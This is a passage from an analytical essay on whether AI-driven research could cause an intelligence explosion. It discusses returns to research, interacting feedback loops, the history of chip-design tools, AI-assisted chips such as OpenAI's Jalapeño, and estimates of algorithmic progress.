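| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 | Few data |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | Few data |

Once AI does all of the research, the loop sustains acceleration whenever the return to research is above 1. With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort.

Forethought illustrates this with a company that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the company can then run two AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The company needs 6 papers from two researchers and then 18 from four, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take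 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

Software can improve quickly at first even when feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before. If the first took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

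Eth and Davidson put the current return at roughly 1 to 4. They start from estimates like those for computer vision and allow up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply one another, such as better training combined with better prompting. They allow up to another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. Adjusting upward is reasonable in both cases, but the size of each adjustment is largely guesswork.

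They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing fast, and some of it may have depended on ever larger experiments. They also expect better software to reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more of them on the same chips. Their final range includes the threshold, and they consider an explosion at least fairly likely but are not confident it would happen.

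All of these estimates depend on choosing the right measure of research effort. In a young field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the number of people in the wider subject, so counting only specialists gives a lower estimate of the return to research. It can also be unclear whether more research caused the progress, since promising results attract researchers. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues found that the data alone gave only weak evidence that more research had raised productivity at all. The evidence for chess was stronger but still easy to overturn, and chess is very different from training language models.

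### Loops that support one another

The calibration covers only the feedback loop through algorithms. AI can also help design chips, and its revenue can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) develops a general theory of such networks of feedback loops, and Cunningham and colleagues use that theory to extend their own model.

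Several feedback loops can sustain acceleration together even if none could do so alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware raises its own yearly improvement by 0.7 percent and the other's by 0.4 percent. If only one of them improved, its growth rate would fall toward zero. But if both improve by 1 percent, each one's yearly improvement rises by 1.1 percent, so growth in both accelerates. In general, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these elasticities exceeds one. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the network amplifies a balanced improvement in all its parts.

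Leaving out the other loops therefore means the calibration understates the overall potential for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues left them out partly for simplicity and partly because a loop through the economy takes longer, as companies have to earn money, order chips and build data centres. Including the economy would also require estimating five more elasticities, some of which there is little evidence about.

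The same reasoning applies to companies that learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold together while each is below it on its own, if improvements at one raise the productivity of the others. Measurements inside a single company could miss this.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

A feedback loop strong enough to sustain acceleration may not stay that strong. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts.

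Suppose that training has two necessary parts, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. At first, cutting that part's computing use by 10 percent cuts the total by 5 percent. Once AI has made the part ten times as efficient, it accounts for only about 9 percent of the computing power training still needs, so another 10 percent cut reduces the total by less than 1 percent. The feedback is now less than a fifth as strong, even though AI is as good at the work as before. Progress stalls until AI learns to improve the other part too.

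A spurt can also end at a natural limit. If software uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, better software can at most double that. Spurts seem most likely where AI can check its own results with little compute, as when it makes a model run faster. Checking whether a new model design is better takes much more compute, because it requires training a model.

METR found some evidence for this pattern when it gave AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who soon strip the lower branches. More capable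 models could find harder improvements, so the result may not hold for later models.

Acceleration could also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. The loop through algorithms depends on AI getting better at finding better algorithms, not at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract. If the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubled but each gain added half as much to those broader abilities, they would improve no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid gains in software, games and mathematics and slow ones in messier work.

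The possibility of an acceleration confined to AI research weakens Christiano's argument that AI would already be transforming other industries by the time it doubled the pace of its own research. It also makes the overlap model incomplete, because people outside AI companies might see little change during the acceleration. But a narrow acceleration could broaden. An AI working only on benchmarks might, for instance, discover how to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would be useful almost anywhere.

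### How long each round takes

The equations so far assume that better AI helps research immediately. Burtsev adds the delay before an improvement reaches a working model, and describes feedback by a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. This number measures how much a small gain in AI's research ability boosts later research, relative to how fast research gets harder. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If capability is the logarithm of efficiency, the reproduction number equals the strength of the loop, which the calibration put at a little under 0.6.

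In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Progress can therefore be very fast while feedback is below the threshold, or slow while it is above, so a steep benchmark graph is poor evidence that feedback has passed the threshold. Measuring how much each new model adds to research would be more informative.

The delay limits how fast gains can multiply. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year, however many chips the company has. With a three-month cycle, the limit would be about fivefold per year.

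In Burtsev's model, research also gets harder as one approach nears its limits, which eventually brings the reproduction number back below 1. He chose invented values that put human-level AI 24 years away and superintelligence 96 years away without feedback. Feedback that never reached the threshold cut the time to superintelligence to 74 years. With stronger feedback, the reproduction number rose slightly above 1 and fell back well before human-level AI, yet superintelligence arrived after 25 years. These results show that a brief period above the threshold can have a lasting effect and that feedback below it can save decades, but the dates are useless as forecasts because the inputs are invented. A new scientific approach could start another period of acceleration in the model, so AI might cross the threshold several times.

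*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the extreme case of growth to infinity in finite time. The important quantity in his account is the generation time, which is how long one round of feedback takes. Suppose capability starts at 2 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If growth is continuous, capability reaches infinity after half a year. If the gain instead arrives once a year, capability goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fourth year. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.

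Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so the rounds must shorten quickly enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their total length grows without limit. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do, because they add up to two years. The total gain must also grow without limit, but the gain per round doesn't have to increase.

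Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI can shrink towards zero. A company can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that alone soon stops helping. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Forethought replies that training can get faster as well as better. A thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model. This could make the time between generations much shorter, but testing and experiments would still take some time.

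He therefore suggests a sequence of phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off near some limit. In this account, the acceleration is temporary and overlaps with the handover of research from people to AI. But if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, even with no further acceleration.

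Ord also warns against reading too much into measured elasticities. An elasticity above one is some evidence for an explosion, but it describes only the measured range. Growth to infinity depends on what happens at every later level of capability, which no current measurement can establish.

### Doubts about an explosive phase

The most general objection is that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. The philosopher Thorstad gives several examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold.

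Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because the acceleration has to continue over a huge range. He rightly warns about extrapolation. A 1960 model based on the accelerating growth of the world's population predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

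But falling research productivity doesn't show that feedback must die out. Jones's equation already includes it as β, and the outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. The chip example suggests a high return. Between 1971 and 2014, hardware performance doubled about every two years, for a total of about 21 doublings, while the research effort needed to sustain this rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of performance. This estimate uses the same shortcut that went wrong for chess, and chips could not do the research themselves. Still, if they had added research effort in proportion to their performance, the loop would have been well above the threshold.

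Thorstad's argument is much more persuasive against Good's claim that an explosion follows "unquestionably" once machines can design better machines than it is against the prospect of an acceleration that lasts for a few doublings. Forethought accepts that the return to software research must eventually fall to zero, because there must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above the level of human researchers, since people are just the first species clever enough to do science.

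In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert objects that friction will use up much of each gain. Burtsev's model accounts for this friction through the share of each improvement that survives testing and integration and reaches the next model. If only 60 percent survives, the loop needs a strength of about 1.7 before losses to reach the threshold. Friction therefore makes acceleration harder but not impossible, and companies have strong reasons to reduce it. They may not succeed, because if AI produces results faster than people can review them, the share that survives could fall as the potential gain rises.

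Whether Lambert's forecast of nearly linear progress conflicts with rapid feedback depends on the measure. On a graph of ECI scores, a straight line means exponential growth in effective compute. If people kept adding chips and researchers at the same rate, feedback below the threshold would make that line steeper and then leave it straight. Lambert would be wrong if the line kept getting steeper after people stopped adding chips and researchers.

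## The record of computing hardware

Engineers have used computers to help build better computers for about seventy years. If partial feedback speeds up progress, there should be some sign of it over that long a period. The tools should have had little effect on the trend if feedback matters only once machines can do the researchers' own work.

### Seventy years of tools

The earliest feedback came through software. In 1952 Grace Hopper completed A-0, a forerunner of the compiler, which is a program that translates instructions people can read into instructions a machine can run. Ten years later Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp itself, then used it to compile its own code. A compiler that produces fast programs can make a faster copy of itself this way. This is a literal form of self-improvement, but the gain comes only once. The faster copy produces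 the same programs as before in less time, so compiling it again changes nothing until a person finds another way to speed programs up.

In 1962, Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute proposed a programme he later called bootstrapping. His researchers would build computer tools for their own work, then use those tools to build the next set. By 1968 the group could demonstrate the mouse, linked documents and shared editing on screen. Hanson said during the 2008 debate that he had modelled UberTool, his imaginary self-improving company, on Engelbart's plan. Engelbart's ideas eventually reached nearly every office, but his group never got far ahead of the rest of the industry. One likely reason is that its tools made it easier to write and share work, which was only a small part of inventing a better computer.

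Chip design offers a stronger case, because computers took over work that engineers had done by hand. Engineers drew the layout of all 2,300 transistors in Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, by hand. In 1973 Laurence Nagel, working under Donald Pederson at Berkeley, released SPICE, a program that predicts how a circuit will behave before anyone makes it. Each mistake it caught could save a manufacturing run. In the 1980s programs began to decide where components should go and how to wire them together. One method, which IBM researchers published in 1983, makes random changes to a layout and, early on, accepts some that make it worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck on the first decent arrangement. Later in the decade engineers could describe what a circuit should do and let software choose the components.

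By 2013, as Yudkowsky noted, the largest Core i7 processor had over two billion transistors, and nobody could have designed it without computers. If an engineer could draw 100 transistors a day, a rate chosen only for illustration, drawing the processor by hand would take 80,000 engineer-years.

Chip design tools did an enormous amount of work, but most of it was needed because chips had become more complex. A faster computer can lay out more transistors, but the next chip has more transistors to lay out. Much of the gain from using faster computers to design chips therefore went into keeping design feasible.

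Chip designers began using machine learning more recently. In 2021 Google researchers reported a system that arranged the large blocks of a chip in under six hours. Other specialists disputed that it beat existing software, but Google used it in designing the chips that train its AI models. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's language models, found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming generation of those chips.

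### AI-assisted chips in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first chip, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI credited its own models with helping to finish the chip in nine months. In *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, Shilov (2026) complained that the companies disclosed hardly any details.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, adds that the chip's nine months of development ran from the initial design to tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Engineers used AI to try out possible circuits and shorten each cycle of designing, measuring and checking. AI also improved the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power onto the chip. In tests on three publicly available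 models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems at peak output. OpenAI attributes these gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together around language models, so they don't measure what AI added to the design.

*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how OpenAI's models improved circuits in Jalapeño and how OpenAI applied the same approach to chips from AMD, a rival of Nvidia. Ferreira (2026) reports the year's best-known figure, a 14% gain for AMD, in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. PPA is power, performance and area, which chip designers trade off against one another. The work reportedly completed a year of development in less than five months.

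A 14 percent gain in PPA (power, performance and area) is useful but not dramatic. The number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years, and at that pace a 14 percent increase takes about four and a half months. The comparison is loose, since PPA and transistor counts measure different things. The shorter schedule could matter more, because a company can benefit from it again on every new chip, but the size of the benefit depends on how long the rest of the project takes. If a chip takes three years from first idea to delivery, and AI cuts one of those years to five months, the whole project goes only about 1.24 times as fast.

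### Steady growth from rising effort

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and chip makers kept up roughly that pace for decades. Transistor counts doubled just under 20 times in the roughly 40 years between the 4004 and the two-billion-transistor Core i7.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7 percent a year. They divided the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the pay of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

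Feedback therefore overlapped with build-out for decades without producing visible acceleration. This is close to the evidence that would count against early feedback, and it refutes any claim that feedback must lead to runaway improvement soon after it starts.

However, the record doesn't show that the tools had no effect. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without SPICE or automated layout, and progress might well have stopped. Suppose, using an invented figure, that design software made each researcher ten times as productive over the period. Then each doubling would have become about 180 times as hard, and the tools and extra spending together would have offset the added difficulty. The same steady trend would appear if the tools had no effect and each doubling had become only 18 times as hard.

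Moore's law may also have been partly a schedule that the industry tried to keep. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel could have adjusted its research spending to match the pace the industry expected. In that case, better tools would have reduced spending without making chips arrive sooner. Spending still rose steeply, so any such savings were smaller than the added cost of increasingly difficult research.

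### Researchers who run on their own chips

People who hold the build-out-first model can reply that the tools never replaced the researchers. Computers got vastly faster between 1971 and 2013, while the brains of the people designing them stayed the same. On this view, the whole history of computing took place below the threshold, so it is not evidence about what happens above it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with chip researchers who are themselves programs running on the chips they design. If their first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months, as it would for people, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The series adds up to 36 months, at which point chip speed would be infinite. In general, this point comes after twice the length of the first doubling. In his continuous version, the researchers benefit from each small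 improvement immediately, and chip speed would become infinite after about 26 months.

He doesn't offer this as a forecast, since chips would reach physical limits first. He concludes only that research should go substantially faster when the researchers can speed themselves up.

In Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. That hardly slows Yudkowsky's researchers, whose speed goes up by 100 percent each time. Physical work slows them far more, because factories have to make test chips, and that doesn't speed up just because the researchers think faster. In the table, the first doubling always takes two years.

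| Assumption | Time for ten doublings | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research, with ever more effort | 20 years | A doubling every two years |
| Researchers run on their own chips | 4 years | Infinite speed at four years |
| The same, but each doubling takes 15% more research | 4.7 years | Infinite speed at 4.7 years |
| The same, and a tenth of the first doubling is physical work of fixed length | 6.2 years | Doublings shorten towards 2.4 months |
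| The same, but half of the first doubling is physical work | 12.3 years | Doublings shorten towards one year |

So harder ideas add about eight months, while a large amount of physical work adds more than seven years. Yudkowsky accepts that very fast researchers would also need fast instruments and machines. The researchers would find ways to simulate or avoid some of the physical work, as SPICE replaced some test chips, but all of it seems unlikely to disappear.

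Yudkowsky once asked a related question of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose graph kept Moore's law on the same line even after a cheap computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine intelligence would keep the law going. If machines were doing the research, a steady pace would require each doubling to take twice as much research as the last, to cancel out the researchers' doubled speed. The measured increase in research per doubling was about 15 percent, and it would be only 28 percent even if design software had made researchers ten times as productive without the measurement capturing it. The difficulty of finding ideas therefore doesn't explain Kurzweil's steady line, though the line could still be right if physical work takes up nearly all the time.

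Yudkowsky's argument is therefore persuasive about machines that do all of the thinking. He imagines minds that run a million times as fast as people, and asks whether anyone would still expect their next generation of hardware to take 18 months. Probably nobody would. But neither this extreme case nor the history of chips shows what would happen at a company where AI does half the design work. Design software took over many tasks, but the number of tasks grew with the chips, so the share of an engineer's time that it saved may have stayed roughly level.

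The hardware record supports the overlap model on timing, because feedback began long before machines could replace engineers. The consequences of that feedback were closer to what the build-out-first model predicts for the years before a threshold. The record doesn't show which model is right about what happens when machines take over most of the research, because that has never happened in chip design. AI research might also respond sooner than chip design did, since a new training method doesn't need a new factory.

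### Buying more chips

Better chips account for only part of the recent growth in computing for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year for the total supply of AI chips, which compounds to nearly 120-fold in four years. Moore's law alone would provide a factor of four in that time. The rest comes mainly from companies buying more chips.

AI sales fund some of the computing hardware, through the economic feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is under way inside AI companies, whether or not AI has yet affected the wider economy.

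Like the loop through algorithms, this loop can be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips, and its methods and the price of chips don't change. If doubling its computing power more than doubles its revenue, the growth rate of its chip stock rises. If revenue rises by only half, the company can buy more chips than before but fewer in proportion to its existing stock, so the growth rate falls.

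Even a weak economic loop matters, because Cunningham and colleagues' full model adds the strengths of three loops, and only the total has to exceed 1. One loop runs through algorithms, another from revenue to training compute and data, and the third from revenue to research compute. They calibrated the algorithm loop at a little under 0.6, so the two economic loops together would need to supply only slightly more than 0.4. Nobody has measured whether they do. The model also assumes that spending on chips rises in proportion to revenue, which might not hold for a company short of electricity.

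Investors' expectations make the economic loop harder to classify. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). According to WWT's *AMD and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership*, AMD in return gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares on set terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. If OpenAI pays a negligible price for the shares, every $100 in AMD's share price is worth up to $16 billion to OpenAI.

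The value of that warrant depends partly on what investors think AI will earn years from now. A model that impresses them can therefore bring in money for chips long before it earns that much itself. This is a kind of feedback, because the AI's capability attracts the money, but the money comes from outside investors and depends on their forecasts. If they lose confidence, the supply of chips can slow even while the models continue to improve. Chips bought this way fit best under build-out. Because the growth of chips depends partly on AI progress, a forecaster who treats it as a fixed outside input will probably underestimate how fast it can rise or fall.

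The deal with AMD also shows that the word "loop" can easily mislead. AMD describes a loop in which OpenAI gives it early information about where models are heading and AMD builds chips to suit. Chip makers have worked with large customers in this way for decades. This cooperation is AI feedback only to the extent that AI designs the chips.

Jalapeño connects the economic loop with the technical one. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, writes that OpenAI is limited by electricity for its data centres, not by budget or floor space. A chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt would then let OpenAI run about 1.5 times as much AI on the same power supply. OpenAI expects the saving to let revenue grow faster than the cost of serving customers and so support further investment in models and infrastructure.

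### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, divides AI's possible feedback into three loops according to what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the chip-equipment maker ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips. The paper describes its estimates as very rough, and they assume full automation of the relevant work and no obstacles such as regulation.

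| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Possible gain in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then about a year to make as many new chips as already exist | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

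The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. For chip technology, the main evidence is the past return to chip research, about five doublings for each doubling of effort. That effort included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so automating only the thinking would achieve less. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots could build new robots twice as fast, as long as raw materials don't become too scarce. The estimated chance of sustaining acceleration is 75 percent for the software and chip technology loops together, and 90 percent for all three.

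Davidson and colleagues expect software to be fully automated first, because software work is done entirely on computers and AI companies already have access to their own records and working methods. Chip research depends more on skills that specialists pass on in person, and testing an idea often means making something. They expect production to be automated last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

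This is the order in which the loops become fully automated. Partial feedback in chip technology began with the design tools of the 1970s, well before AI wrote any of its own training code. Davidson and colleagues also expect the software loop to keep running after the others start. Even if it had nearly stopped, better chips would give it new room for improvement.

Once AI does most of the research, the strength of the software loop will largely determine whether the chip build-out still matters. In Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario, software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months on existing chips. Further build-out would then matter little during that period, as the build-out-first model predicts. In their gradual scenario, software and chip design together are too weak to sustain acceleration. Progress starts at about the 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds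 up only as AI and robots expand the whole chip industry, so feedback and build-out overlap throughout.

The "bumpy" scenario fits neither model very well. Software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then slows down. Significantly superhuman AI requires better chips and more factories, which arrive more slowly at first. Progress therefore depends mainly on build-out, then on software feedback, and then on the construction of chips and factories again, this time with AI doing much of the work. A company that stopped investing in chips during the burst, believing that only software now mattered, would be badly placed when hardware set the pace again.

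## The record of algorithmic progress

In Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario, software alone raises effective compute a millionfold on the chips that companies already own. That requires algorithms to keep improving after the supply of chips stops growing. The build-out-first model depends on this more than the overlap model does, because it treats further build-out as unimportant once self-improvement takes over. The record contains no direct test of this, because AI companies have never stopped adding chips. Algorithms have improved while computing power has grown, so researchers have to work out afterwards how much each contributed to progress.

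### Measuring what compute does not explain

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency. They record how capable models are and how much compute went into training them, estimate how much capability the extra compute should have added, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. That remainder also includes the effects of anything the calculation leaves out, such as better training data. Economists measure technological progress similarly, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain.

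The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 test results from language models dating from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to three, or about 22,000-fold over the period. The estimate covers only pretraining. Growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

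Later estimates try to include the rest of the training process. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derived a rate of about 3.5 times a year from METR's time horizon. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and estimated progress across the whole process at about ten times a year.

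| Estimate | Scope | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 times; 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Whole process, but mostly pretraining in practice | About 3.5 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Whole process | About 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. One method is to pick a level of capability and track how much compute models need to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the yearly gain would be 5 to the power of 12, or about 240 million times. The other method is to fit a statistical model to many results. Ho did this but wrongly assumed that every company had equally good methods at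 any given date, and Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Some progress clearly doesn't need more compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute and does far better on a standard test of knowledge. The comparison implies algorithmic gains of a factor of 2 to 5 per year. But a small model can be trained on text generated by a larger one, and the usual estimates exclude the compute used for the larger model.

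A tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with the methods researchers have invented. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho finds it implausible that the differences produced a million-fold gain and offers two explanations. One is that a few methods become more valuable as training runs grow, and the other is that much of the gain actually comes from better data.

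### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by measuring how much individual changes contributed. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component from a model, retrain it and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well as before. They tested well-known changes to the optimiser, the learning schedule and the internal arithmetic. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

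The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design that Gundlach and colleagues used as a baseline, but combining all the changes gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for methods whose value depends on the size of the training run. They compared the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The Transformer handles a whole passage in parallel and underlies today's language models. They trained both at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A Transformer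 stripped of its later refinements improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one.

If the trend continues to 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers increases training efficiency 352-fold. The other large gain came in 2022, when researchers found that their models had been too big for the amount of text used to train them. Correcting this gives a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale and less at smaller scales. The remaining improvements contribute another factor of 2.6, which brings the combined gain to about 3,360-fold.

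These factors multiply, so logarithms are the fair way to divide the gain among them. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain, and the Transformer alone for 72 percent. Progress was far slower in small training runs. At 10^16 arithmetic operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same modern Transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage keeps widening. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over a plain Transformer stays constant at twofold, so that comparison shows no growth. A forecaster could mistake the 63 percent growth for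 a steady supply of new ideas.

The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. The largest LSTM runs used under 10^17 operations, but the 352-fold gain for 2023 is estimated at about 10^22, which extends the trend line by a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. LSTMs might also have scaled better with as much tuning as Transformers have received. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the one Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain.

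Other evidence suggests that they may have understated how much depends on scale. They treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which that gain rises with compute, to 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, though nobody has measured this properly. It rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from.

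### What happens if compute stops growing

Forecasts usually treat capability as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or C = A·T. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from Gundlach's results that this equation is wrong, and give an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T)·T. In that version, a better algorithm helps only as long as there is enough compute to exploit it.

The table compares the equations. Both A and T start at 1, in units chosen to make them comparable. Every year, efficiency triples and compute quadruples, until compute stops growing at the end of year 3.

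| Year | Compute, T | Efficiency, A | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 64 | 81 | 5,184 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 64 | 243 | 15,552 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 46,656 | 4,096 |

The columns are identical until the freeze, so a forecaster can't use the record up to then to determine which equation is right. After the freeze, capability keeps tripling under the first equation and stops at 4,096 under the second. Automating research wouldn't help under the second, because even a thousandfold better algorithm would have no effect until the company had more chips. If the company then quadrupled its compute in year 6, capability would jump 16-fold to 65,536 as the stored-up methods came into use. Build-out would again determine the pace of progress, as in the "bumpy" scenario.

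The truth must lie between the two, since Gundlach and colleagues did find gains at small scale. Forethought made a rough estimate using an earlier version of their figures, which runs to 2025. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, so freezing compute would have roughly halved the rate of progress. But nearly all of that slower progress comes from the Transformer, and a company that froze its compute today would need to find a comparable innovation.

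Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reach a similar conclusion using a different method. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. But they assume that experimental compute is the only input to new algorithms, which rules out a software-only acceleration, so their result isn't evidence against one.

Another reading of the same history is much more favorable to a software-only phase. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because large training runs were coming. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody had much reason to look for an algorithm that needed more compute than anyone could afford, or any way to check that it worked. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, researchers might instead look for methods that make better use of the compute they have, as academic laboratories already do.

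The NanoGPT contest is a small test of whether algorithms can keep improving on fixed hardware, because every entrant trains the model on eight chips of the same type. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain.

Most of the ideas came from elsewhere, however. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of existing work another 3-fold, and ideas that contributors invented for the contest only 1.6-fold. One invention, an optimiser called Muon, cut the training time by 21 percent, and developers later used it to train models thousands of times larger. So people can find valuable methods at a small, fixed scale. But a 1.6-fold gain in 22 months is much slower than the usual estimates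 of a 3-fold gain per year, although a few dozen volunteers are a poor guide to what a company with millions of AI researchers could do.

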